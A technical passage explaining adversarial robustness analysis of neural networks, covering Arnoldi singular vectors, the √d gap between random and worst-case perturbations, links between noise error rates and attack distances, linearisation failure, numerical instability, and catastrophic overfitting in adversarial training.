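Since the 1990s, weather forecasters have also computed the leading singular vectors of their models. The usual algorithm needs a linearised version of the model to compute Jv and an adjoint to compute Jᵀu, and both take a lot of work to write and maintain for a conventional model. A neural network's adjoint is a backward pass, so a tester with full access can usually avoid this work. Arnoldi singular vectors are useful when the tester can only run the model forward, or wants to measure growth over a finite step.

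Let M(x) be the forecast from state x. For a unit vector q and a step size h, the method replaces the derivative Jq by the difference between two forecasts, divided by h:

[M(x + hq) − M(x)]/h

It then combines many such differences:

1. Draw a random unit vector q₁.
2. Run the model from x + hq₁, subtract the unperturbed forecast and divide by h to get a vector w.
3. Record how far w extends along each q found so far, and subtract those parts from w.
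4. Record the length of the remainder and rescale it to length 1. This is the next q.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new q, m times in all.
6. Compute the singular vectors of the small matrix H that contains the recorded numbers, and use their entries as weights on the q vectors.

Column j of H describes how a perturbation along qⱼ evolves. If the model is linear and H includes the length of the last remainder, H describes exactly how any mixture of the q vectors evolves, so its leading singular vector gives the mixture that grows most.

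In the example with two variables, starting from q₁ = (0, 1) gives w = (3, 1). Its part along q₁ is 1, and the remainder is (3, 0), so q₂ = (1, 0). Running the model from q₂ gives (2, 0), and the recorded matrix is:

H = [1 0; 3 2]

Its leading right singular vector is (0.85, 0.53), which corresponds to 0.85q₁ + 0.53q₂ = (0.53, 0.85). Two perturbed forecasts recover the exact singular vector, which breeding would miss. But if the search starts at (1, 0), the model returns (2, 0), nothing remains after step 3, and the search ends with a growth of only 2. The method can find only directions in the span of the q vectors, known as a Krylov subspace, which is tiny for a real weather model.

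Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, tried this on the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model from Huawei. They perturbed temperature and wind north of 35° latitude, about 13 million variables, and measured the size of the perturbations by a form of energy so that temperature and wind could be compared. The search used eight random starting patterns and twelve rounds, giving a 96-dimensional subspace. They set h to 500, only about 0.14 per variable in their scaled units, and repeated the experiment every day from December 2024 to February 2025.

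Random perturbations shrank sharply in the first 24 hours and took about four days to return to their original size. The Arnoldi perturbations grew from the start. Their temperature changes were concentrated near the surface and their wind changes in the jet streams, where small changes can have large effects. The leading vectors grew only slightly faster than lower-ranked ones, which Winkler and Denhard attribute to the small size of the subspace.

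The experiment shows that 96 forecasts are enough to find growing perturbations, but not that these are close to the worst case, because Winkler and Denhard did not compare them with exact singular vectors. Random noise is also easy to beat on this model, because Pangu-Weather compresses its input internally and filters out much of the noise. What survives the first day soon forms patterns like those of the Arnoldi vectors and begins to grow. Rescaling the surviving part to its original size would produce a bred vector after one cycle. A comparison with bred vectors would show how much of the Arnoldi vectors' advantage over random noise comes from finding the fastest-growing direction and how much from leaving out the noise that the network removes.

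Choosing the step size h again involves a compromise. Each difference between forecasts includes the model's nonlinear behaviour at size h, but combining the differences assumes that the effects of perturbations add. Winkler and Denhard suggest setting h to between 0.1 and 0.6 times the distance between two plausible starting states, and treat a perturbation that fails to grow immediately as a sign that h is too large. The growth calculated from H for the final perturbation is an estimate, which the tester can check with one more forecast.

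## How worst-case directions compare with random ones

A random perturbation needs no gradient, surrogate model or access to the network's scores, but it is a much weaker attack than a computed one, as Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment showed. For a linear classifier, geometry alone produces this kind of gap in strength, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a successful attack is evidence of danger under ordinary noise, and about whether the number of inputs explains why networks are so easy to fool.

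### The √d law

Let d be the number of inputs, g the unit vector that points from the input straight towards the class boundary, and u a unit vector with a random direction. A step of length r along u moves the input r(u·g) closer to the boundary, where u·g is the overlap between the two directions. If the first axis lies along g, the overlap is u₁, the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, and they all have the same average because all directions are equally likely. Each square therefore averages 1/d, and the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size.

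Suppose the boundary of a linear classifier is at distance ρ from an input with d dimensions. A step of length ρ along the worst-case direction g reaches the boundary, while a step along a random direction has to be about √d·ρ long.

| Input | d | √d |
|---|---|---|
| Two-input classifier | 2 | 1.4 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 388 |

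The length √d·ρ is only a rough scale, because some shorter random perturbations cross the boundary and some longer ones don't. When d is large, √d·u₁ nearly follows the standard normal distribution, so the share of random perturbations of length r that cross the boundary is about Φ(−√d·ρ/r), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below t. This share is about 16% at r = √d·ρ, 2.3% at half that length, and one in 3.5 million at a fifth of it. It never exceeds one half, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

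The ratio can grow without the classifier becoming more fragile. Suppose the two-input classifier received another 150,526 inputs and gave them all zero weight. The minimal perturbation would still have length 0.67, but the typical length for a random perturbation would rise from 0.95 to about 260, because nearly all the noise would fall on inputs with zero weight.

An ℓ∞ budget gives almost the same ratio. If each input coordinate changes by ε with a random sign, the harm typically changes by about ε‖v‖₂, where v is the gradient of the harm. FGSM increases the harm by ε‖v‖₁. If the entries of v follow a bell curve, this is about 0.8√d times as much, or about 310 times for an ImageNet photograph.

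### Random subspaces and nearly flat boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d law to a case between random noise and a full attack. They draw a random subspace with m dimensions and look for the smallest harmful perturbation inside it. Only the part of g that lies in the subspace helps, and its squared length averages m/d, by the same argument that gave 1/d for one direction. The perturbation must therefore be about √(d/m) times the minimal distance. This factor is √d when m = 1, as for random noise, and falls to 1 when m = d, where the search is an ordinary attack.

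Because of the square root, even a small amount of choice helps the tester. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10. For an ImageNet photograph, a tester who can freely combine 1,505 random directions needs a perturbation 10 times the minimal one, compared with 388 times for a single random direction.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a version for non-linear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, where it bends most sharply. The proof requires this radius to be at least 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, multiplied by a constant close to 1 when m is large. For a random subspace with m = 0.01d, the radius must be roughly 500 times the distance. The condition is much harder to meet for a single random direction, which in an ImageNet photograph requires a radius more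 than 750,000 times the distance.

They then measured the factor on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and a search similar to DeepFool. At m = 0.01d, the average factor exceeded √(d/m) by 4% for two ImageNet networks, 5% for an MNIST network and 10% for a CIFAR-10 network. The agreement was at least as good for larger subspaces. These results strongly support the law at these values of m, but the averages don't cover values close to m = 1.

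Another demonstration used a subspace that was not strictly random. It was spanned by shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. A combination of these words changed an image's predicted class to "pineapple" without visibly changing the image. The √(d/m) factor applies only to subspaces unrelated to the network, because a subspace built from the network's own weights, like Johnson and Rim's seven directions, can contain far more of the gradient.

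### Noise biased towards an attack

The √d law compares an attack with noise that has no preferred direction. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, studies what happens in between. He takes the direction v that an attack has found, with length 1, and tests noise that leans towards it:

1. Draw a vector of d independent standard normal values and add κv to it.
2. Rescale the sum to the size of the attack's perturbation.
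3. Add it to the input and check whether the prediction is wrong.

Directional risk is the probability of a wrong prediction under the noise. Rossolini estimated it from 256 draws per input. The noise has no bias at κ = 0 and approaches the attack itself as κ grows. This κ is unrelated to the confidence setting in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is also written κ.

The random part of the vector has a length of about √d, so the cosine between the noise and v averages about κ/√(d + κ²). Rossolini proposes κ* = d^(1/4) as a reference value at which the noise is still statistically close to unbiased noise. For an ImageNet photograph, κ* is just under 20 and the cosine is 0.05, so the noise makes an angle of about 87° with the attack direction, compared with 90° for unbiased noise.

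To check this choice, he ranked inputs by their risk under unbiased noise and at various values of κ. The rankings agreed closely at κ = 2 and less well as κ increased. At κ* the agreement was still fairly high but had begun to fall quickly. This supports κ* as a rough upper limit for ranking inputs, but it doesn't show that the probability of error at κ* is close to that under unbiased noise.

The main experiment used 2,000 ImageNet validation images and four pretrained networks: ResNet-50, WideResNet-101, VGG-16 and ViT-B, a vision transformer. The table shows results for ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. PGN is a momentum attack that adds noise at each step and steers toward flat regions of the loss, and DN is Rossolini's directional noisy attack. The last two columns show the κ at which the average risk reached 25% and the corresponding cosine.

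| Attack | Success rate | Average risk at κ* | κ for 25% risk | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 | 0.11 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 | 0.13 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 0.079 | 54 | 0.14 |
| PGN | 100% | 0.061 | 67 | 0.17 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 153 | 0.37 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 | 0.53 |

PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every image, but noise that leaned slightly towards its perturbations caused errors only 1.5% of the time. FGSM failed to fool the network on 7% of the images, but noise that leaned slightly towards its perturbations caused errors about six times as often. The other three networks showed the same pattern. The error rate under this noise ranged from 0.9% for ViT-B to 1.9% for VGG-16 with 20 steps of PGD, and from 4.5% to 13.0% with FGSM.

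The directional noisy attack searches for high-risk directions. At each step it draws ten noisy copies of the input, biased towards the current perturbation with κ = 100 and rescaled to the same size. It adds up the loss gradients at the copies, combines the sum with momentum from earlier steps, moves the perturbation and projects it back into the budget. The first step has no current perturbation to use, so it draws random points within the budget. Ten steps with ten copies each take 100 gradients, as many as a 100-step PGD attack. Raising κ in the search makes the attack behave more like PGD, which gives narrower results, while κ = 0 makes it ineffective after the first step.

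The attack had the highest risk at κ* in almost every setting. On ViT-B, it tied with FGSM at 4/255 and came marginally behind it in one ℓ2 test, and it succeeded on 78% of the images, while PGD succeeded on nearly all of them. Rossolini presents the attack as a way to find failures that noise might cause, not as a replacement for worst-case attacks.

He interprets PGD's low risk as a sign that it exploits very narrow regions of error. A low risk at κ* isn't enough to show this, because a linear classifier also has a low risk there. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs and v points straight at the boundary, beyond which every prediction is wrong. Noise with κ = κ* must be about 20 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cross it half of the time. At ten times the distance, the risk is practically zero, even though the region of error fills half of the input space.

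The sixfold difference in risk between FGSM and PGD is better evidence. On a linear classifier, both methods would end at the same perturbation, so their risks would be equal. The difference must therefore come from the network's non-linearity, probably because PGD adjusts its direction to details of the loss that exist only near its path.

But the size of that difference depends on the norm. Rossolini gives noise an ℓ∞ size of ε by rescaling a vector of normally distributed entries until the largest equals ε. With 150,528 entries, the largest is typically about 4.6 times the standard deviation, so most pixels change by far less than ε. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, which makes its perturbation over four times as long as the noise in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 tests avoid this mismatch. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 on ResNet-50, the risk at κ* was 0.053 for 20-step PGD and 0.117 for FGSM, a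 ratio of about two instead of six.

### From a successful attack to danger under noise

Safety engineers who test with attacks often treat an input as unsafe when an attack on it succeeds. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An attack of a certain size makes the network misclassify this input.
2. In use, noise will change the input by at least that much.
3. Noise of that size has a real chance of causing an error.
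4. The input is therefore unsafe under noise.

The main objection, that attacks find very rare events, concerns the third premise. Suppose an attack makes a linear ImageNet classifier misclassify an input by moving it twice the distance to the decision boundary. Random noise of the same length would cross the boundary only if its component towards the boundary were 194 times its typical size, which will never happen.

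Rossolini's experiments support the objection for real networks. He drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per input and counted the input as misclassified if any of them caused an error. For ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, this search still found far fewer misclassified inputs than the attacks did until the budget became large.

The second premise greatly understates the noise. Noise with an ℓ2 length of 1, spread over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of 0.0026 per value, which is less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image (0.0039). The noise in Rossolini's ℓ∞ test at 4/255 is also below one level. Sensor noise affects every pixel, so its total length grows as √d, which cancels the attack's √d advantage.

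Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the link exactly for linear classifiers. If noise has standard deviation σ per input and causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the boundary is:

ρ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Equivalently, μ = Φ(−ρ/σ), and the number of inputs has dropped out.

| ρ/σ | Error rate under noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
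| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

For example, if noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1% error rate, there must be an error at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise typically has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. So an error rate that sounds acceptable in noise implies a misclassified image that looks almost identical to the original.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the linear prediction. The prediction was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise.

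The agreement can be looser for individual images. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network classify a picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. This rate implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack made the network output "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. The noise error rate for one wrong class therefore doesn't show how close errors of other classes are.

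When a network's decision boundary is curved, the distance from a clean image to its nearest error doesn't determine the noise error rate. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier makes errors only inside a small ball of radius 0.1, centred 0.3 away from the image. An attack finds an error at distance 0.2, so the linear formula predicts a 2.3% error rate at σ = 0.1. The true rate is practically zero, because noise of typical length 5.54 almost never lands in the ball. If instead the classifier is right everywhere within 5 of the image and wrong everywhere beyond, the formula predicts no errors, but the classifier gets nearly all noisy images wrong.

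Ford and colleagues' result holds for every classifier, but it concerns the noisy images rather than the clean one. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary gives the greatest distance possible for a given error rate. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD. All five networks they examined were already close to this limit.

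The inequality links failed attacks to a low error rate under noise. If most images with noise of σ = 0.1 were more than 0.5 away from any error, the error rate under that noise would have to be below one in 3.5 million. Failed attacks alone can't establish that distance, but a certificate could. A tester can't infer the rate from a successful attack without also having reason to think that the boundary is nearly flat.

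There is also evidence that training can improve one kind of robustness at the expense of the other. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, varied how strongly individual units in a network responded to one class over the rest. Making the units less selective raised a ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but made the network less robust to FGSM and PGD attacks. This is evidence against using attacks as a general substitute for tests with realistic corruptions. It doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues' formula, because the corruptions included much more than independent pixel noise.

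Both sides of the dispute can be right, because Rossolini compares attacks with noise of the same total size, while Ford and colleagues compare them with noise of a given strength per pixel. The second comparison is usually closer to the conditions a safety engineer has to deal with. A reasonable procedure is to estimate ρ with a minimal-perturbation attack, divide it by the σ expected in use, and run noise trials on the inputs with the lowest ratios. Rossolini's results suggest that the network's confidence can also help to choose these inputs. At κ = 5, the inputs with a risk near 1 were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, while those classified with high confidence had a risk close to zero.

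### Does the number of inputs explain fragility?

Image size alone can't explain why image classifiers are fragile, even though the ratio between random and worst-case perturbations grows as √d. Suppose every input in class 1 consists of d ones, and every input in class 2 of d minus-ones. A classifier that adds up an input's values and checks the sign has its boundary at a distance of √d, which is 388 for ImageNet-sized inputs. A classifier with random weights can also get both classes right, if necessary after reversing the signs of all its weights, but its boundary is typically only about 1 away.

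| Classifier | Worst-case perturbation | Typical random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 388 | 150,528 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 388 |

The ratio between the columns is √d for both classifiers, yet one tolerates perturbations hundreds of times larger than the other. They differ in the cosine between the gradient and the direction that separates the classes. This cosine is 1 for the sum and about 1/√d for random weights, because random weights are unrelated to the classes.

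Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that even an optimal classifier is less robust to worst-case noise than to average noise, so this gap can't be what makes neural networks unusually fragile. They instead compare a network's worst case with an optimal classifier's and attribute the difference to feature compression, meaning that the network bases its decision on only a small part of what distinguishes the classes.

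In a simple example, class 1 is the point (3, 1) and class 2 is the point (−3, −1). The best boundary lies halfway between them, √10 ≈ 3.16 away from each. A network that uses only the second input also classifies both points correctly, but its boundary is 1 away from each. The ratio of the second distance to the first, 0.32, is the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the line joining the two points.

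Their first theorem shows how a network can end up with such a gradient. It considers a linear network and d classes, each with one training point whose d entries are independent standard normal values. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one tolerates perturbations of length up to about √(d/2), or 274 for ImageNet-sized inputs. The linear network instead outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class at each training point. The score for a class therefore can't depend on any direction that the other d − 1 points span, which leaves only one direction. Each training point has length about √d, but its component along that remaining direction is only about 1. The attacker therefore needs only a perturbation whose length doesn't grow with d.

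The experiments support the explanation in small cases. In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 12 inputs and kept 18 that had perfect training accuracy and the predicted form. These networks tolerated 36% of the perturbation that the optimal classifier could, close to the predicted 33%. For a small ReLU network with 17 inputs, the measured and predicted ratios were both about 15%.

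The evidence from real images is weaker. Gao and colleagues erased part of the digit 7 in five MNIST images until the network classified them as 1, and took half of that change as the optimal classifier's tolerance. The network tolerated between 25% and 82% of that amount. The cosine at the original image was between 0.22 and 0.33, so for four of the five images the cosine underestimated the network's tolerance by half or more. A prediction that followed the gradient along the whole path from the original image to the erased version was close for all but one image.

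The ImageNet test used four photographs of English springers, each paired with the most similar photograph of an Afghan hound. An attack made the network output "Afghan hound" with a perturbation 6% to 8% as long as half the distance between the two photographs. A classifier that compares raw pixels with stored photographs would tolerate perturbations up to that half-distance, but it would be very inaccurate on new images. The optimal classifier for photographs is unknown, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the network's fragility is avoidable.

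*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a theorem about untrained two-class convolutional networks with the usual random initial weights. If no entry of the input x exceeds 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%, and the length of the step doesn't grow with d, the number of entries in x. If most entries are well away from zero, this length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. No attack can do much better in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of that order.

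A simple example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose the output at x is at most 1 in absolute value, and its sign gives the class. Suppose also that the gradient at x has length at least 1 and changes by no more than 1/3 within a distance of 2. The slope along the gradient then stays at 2/3 or more, so moving a distance of 2 along it can change the output by at least 4/3 and flip the sign. Daniely and Mehalel prove that random convolutional networks satisfy conditions like these with high probability. The gradient changes little because a large network spreads it over many inputs.

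The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU. The result shows that a network can be fragile before it has learned anything, so fragility doesn't require compression learned from training data. But nothing makes an untrained network's gradient line up with the input, just as nothing made the random weights in the earlier example line up with the classes. Training could in principle bring the gradient into line with the input.

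One measurement suggests that ordinary training does not move the decision boundary much further from the inputs. *DeepFool* found that the smallest perturbation that changes GoogLeNet's classification averages 0.19% of the image's length. For a random network, the theorem gives a distance of the order of 1/√d, which is 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph. The theorem does not specify the constant, so the close match may be a coincidence. But GoogLeNet's training evidently did not move the boundary hundreds of times further away, which it would have to do to match the best classifier in the example with ones and minus-ones.

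## Where the linear approximation fails

Most of the directions described so far come from a linear approximation of the network at one input. The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, at a rate that depends on the network, its training and the direction of the perturbation. If a tester estimates derivatives by comparing outputs, the approximation also fails when perturbations are so small that rounding errors are larger than their effect.

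### How large the error can be

The linearisation error is the difference between the true loss at x + δ and the straight-line prediction:

r(δ) = L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ

Here g stands for the gradient of the loss at x. Suppose the loss is smooth and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of ℓ2 distance, so that β is the gradient's Lipschitz constant. After a fraction t of the path from x to x + δ, the gradient has changed by at most βt‖δ‖, which changes the slope along δ by at most βt‖δ‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives:

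|r(δ)| ≤ ½β‖δ‖²

For a gradient step of length ε, the predicted gain is ε‖g‖ and the error can be as large as ½βε². This maximum error equals the predicted gain at ε = 2‖g‖/β, so the linear term is sure to dominate only when ε is well below that value. The error is at most 10% of the predicted gain when ε is a tenth of that value, and at most 50% when ε is half of it.

The same reasoning gives a minimum distance to the class boundary. If the margin is m and its gradient has length G at the input and Lipschitz constant β, this minimum is the distance s that solves Gs + ½βs² = m. For the margin 4 − x² at x = 1, one of the examples used for DeepFool, s is 1, which is the true distance, whereas the linear estimate is 1.5. For the margin x² − 1 at x = 3, s is 1.12, but the boundary is 2 away because the margin falls more slowly as x approaches it.

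Below a certain budget, repeated gradient steps are guaranteed to find the worst case even though a single step may miss it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, write the worst-case ℓ2 perturbation as the solution of:

δ = ε∇L(x + δ)/‖∇L(x + δ)‖

They solve the equation by substituting a trial δ into the right-hand side and repeating with the result, which amounts to PGD with a very large step. They show that this converges if K = 2εβ/‖g‖ is less than 1, or equivalently if ε < ‖g‖/(2β). The gradient then changes by less than ‖g‖/2 anywhere in the budget, so it never vanishes, and the maximum must lie on the edge of the budget and satisfy the equation. The gradient also turns slowly enough that each round multiplies the distance between any two trial perturbations by at most K, so the equation has only one solution.

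These thresholds are conservative because β is the largest curvature in any direction, and the loss may curve much less along the perturbation. They are also much lower for an ℓ∞ budget. A sign step that changes each of n inputs by ε has ℓ2 length ε√n, so the error can reach ½βnε², which equals the predicted gain of ε‖g‖₁ when ε = 2‖g‖₁/(βn).

### What a ReLU kink does

The bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually. In a ReLU network, the logits are exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, and at that point the gradient jumps, so no finite β can bound its rate of change there. The derivatives at the starting point also don't determine where the next kink is or how much the slope will change there.

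Adding one ReLU unit to the two-input classifier is enough to show the consequences:

z₁ = 2x₁

z₂ = x₂ + 4·max(0, x₂ − 0.6)

At (1, 0.5) the new unit is off, so the margin (1.5), its gradient (2, −1) and the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary (0.671) are unchanged. But a step against the gradient reaches x₂ = 0.6, where the unit turns on, after a distance of 0.224. From there the margin falls by 4.02 per unit of distance instead of 2.24, so the step reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.472.

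The true minimum distance is even smaller. With the unit on, the margin is 2x₁ − 5x₂ + 2.4. Moving from the starting point against its gradient, (2, −5), reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.9/√29 = 0.353, with the perturbation (−0.13, 0.33). DeepFool would miss this minimum because its first step, (−0.6, 0.3), already changes the class, so the search would stop and report a distance nearly twice the true one.

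| ℓ2 budget | Margin the linearisation predicts | Margin after one gradient step | Lowest margin within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.29 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.51 | −1.33 |

At a budget of 0.2, the linearisation is exact along the gradient, but the gradient is no longer the worst direction. The margin is the smaller of two linear functions, one for each state of the unit, so its lowest value within a budget of ε is the smaller of 1.5 − 2.24ε and 1.9 − 5.39ε. These are equal at ε = 0.127. Below that budget, the gradient gives the exact worst-case direction. Above it, the worst-case direction jumps by 42°. A tester who checked for linearity only along the gradient could therefore wrongly conclude that the gradient still gave the worst case.

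Recomputing the gradient after each step solves the problem here. With a budget and step size of 0.4, the first step is (−0.36, 0.18), which leaves a margin of 0.29, so the prediction is still correct. The unit is now on, so the second step follows the new gradient and adds (−0.15, 0.37). The sum exceeds the budget, and projecting it back to length 0.4 gives (−0.27, 0.29), where the margin is −0.11 and the network misclassifies the input. Further steps approach the true worst case, a margin of −0.25. The method works here because the first step happened to cross the kink. In the earlier one-input example, the slope led away from the kink, and no number of steps from the original input would have helped.

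A large network has many kinks, most of them slight, and over some distance their combined effect can resemble smooth curvature. The threshold 2‖g‖/β is then still a useful guide if β is measured from the change in the gradient over a finite step.

### The linear range depends on direction

A network may be nearly linear over a long distance in one direction and a short distance in another. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures this on a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers. For 50 test digits, it takes the singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian, moves the input along 100 of them, and records how far the input can move before the cosine between the linear approximation and the true output falls below 0.95.

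| Network | Range along leading singular vectors | Range along low-ranked singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Trained | about 0.4 | about 1.2 |

Training lengthened the linear range everywhere, but it remained about three times shorter in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. The ratio is more informative than the distances, because *Neural Expansion* rescales its directions by a factor of 56 in related measurements and does not give the units for this one. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a step along a leading singular vector changes the hidden units' inputs more, so it tends to reach kinks sooner.

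The choice of measure probably exaggerates the contrast, though. The cosine compares whole outputs instead of the changes in them. Suppose the output at the original input is (10, 0), the linear approximation predicts a change of (0, 0.1) and the true change is (0, −0.1). The predicted change is in the opposite direction to the true one, but the cosine is 0.9998. Along a direction with a singular value near zero, the output hardly changes, so the cosine stays close to 1 even when the predicted change is wrong. Dividing the linearisation error by the predicted change would be a fairer test. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* compared FGSM and random directions using a measure without this weakness, and also found the network less linear in the harmful direction.

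### Perturbations too small to measure

Mathematically, a linear approximation becomes more accurate as the perturbation shrinks, but on a computer, estimates based on differences between outputs eventually become less accurate. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues demonstrate this on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026). They perturb the vector that represents the input text by ε along a chosen direction, measure how far the last hidden state moves, and divide by ε. As ε shrinks, this ratio should approach the singular value of that direction.

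At ε = 0.1, the directions ranked broadly as their singular values predict. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the ranking had vanished. Leading singular vectors, trailing ones, single coordinates and a random direction all gave similar and enormous values. Islam and colleagues distinguish three ranges of perturbation size:

- the smallest perturbations round away, and the output stays the same to the last bit;
- slightly larger ones survive, but the rounding errors they set off determine how far the output moves;
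- above that, the true response of the network outweighs the rounding errors.

When a perturbation is small enough, rounding error makes the directions indistinguishable, as a rough calculation shows. For one prompt, Llama's largest singular value was 615 and its fiftieth was 31. Suppose rounding alone moves the output by 10⁻⁴, about the largest movement that Islam and colleagues recorded for Llama on a set of harmful requests. If the network were linear, a perturbation of 0.1 would move the output by 61.5 along the first direction and 3.1 along the fiftieth, so rounding would be negligible. A perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰ would move it by only 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁹, which rounding would hide. Dividing the 10⁻⁴ movement by the size of the perturbation would then give a sensitivity of a million along both directions.

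With 32-bit numbers, Llama's output first changed at a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁰ along each of the 4,096 singular vectors, regardless of their singular values. These transitions occurred at larger perturbations in the coarser 16-bit format and at much smaller ones in the 64-bit format, but they persisted in both.

This collapse matters for methods that subtract two nearly equal outputs, including NES and Arnoldi singular vectors, so their step size h has a lower limit as well as an upper one. If rounding changes the difference between two outputs by η, the error in the estimated slope is up to about ½βh + η/h, which is smallest at h = √(2η/β). Backpropagation doesn't involve this subtraction, so the collapse doesn't affect it in the same way.

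Averaging can reduce the rounding error without a larger step. Islam and colleagues added tiny random perturbations to both points and averaged the outputs before subtracting. Along the leading direction, where the true sensitivity is 615, a single measurement gave a value above 900. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 samples and was stable by 100 samples. Directions with small singular values should need many more samples because their signal is much weaker.

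### Training that bends the loss

Adversarial training with a one-step attack can make linearisation fail at the distance where the attack relies on it. Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at one point per input, x + ε·sign(g). Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can achieve this either by being robust across the whole budget or by having a gradient at x that leads to a harmless point, while harmful perturbations remain elsewhere. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum of the training problem.

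A network with one input can illustrate how the linear approximation fails. Suppose the margin after a perturbation t is |4t − 2| − 1 for t between 0 and 1, and above 1 for negative t. The margin is 1 at t = 0 and falls as t increases from there, so FGSM with a budget of 1 moves straight to t = 1, where the margin is 1 again. The attack fails and the training loss is low, yet the network misclassifies every input between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. A gradient search with steps of 0.25 would find an error on its second step.

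Tramèr and colleagues found the same behaviour in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with adversarial examples from the Step-LL attack. Step-LL takes one sign step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table compares error rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/256 for this network and an ordinary Inception v3.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
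|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The network looked fairly robust when tested with the attack used in training. A random half-step away from the original image more than doubled the error rate, and was more useful than a half-step along the gradient. Even perturbations computed on another network worked better than those computed from the network's own gradient.

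The loss had become more curved near the images. The average gradient was longer than in the ordinary network (0.17 versus 0.10), but the cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss from one step had fallen from 19% to 7% of the loss from an iterative attack.

Adding the random half-step to the training attack did not fix the problem. An MNIST network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of images perturbed by its training attack but only 18% of those perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success training on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't weaken those by changing the shape of its own loss. This raised the one-step share of the loss to between 13% and 18%. The method mainly protected against transferred attacks, and the networks remained vulnerable to iterative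 attacks on their own gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The change can be abrupt. In catastrophic overfitting, a network in one-step adversarial training loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks within an epoch (one pass through the training data), while still resisting the training attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a ResNet18, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whose accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. The table shows two consecutive checkpoints.

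| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten steps of PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

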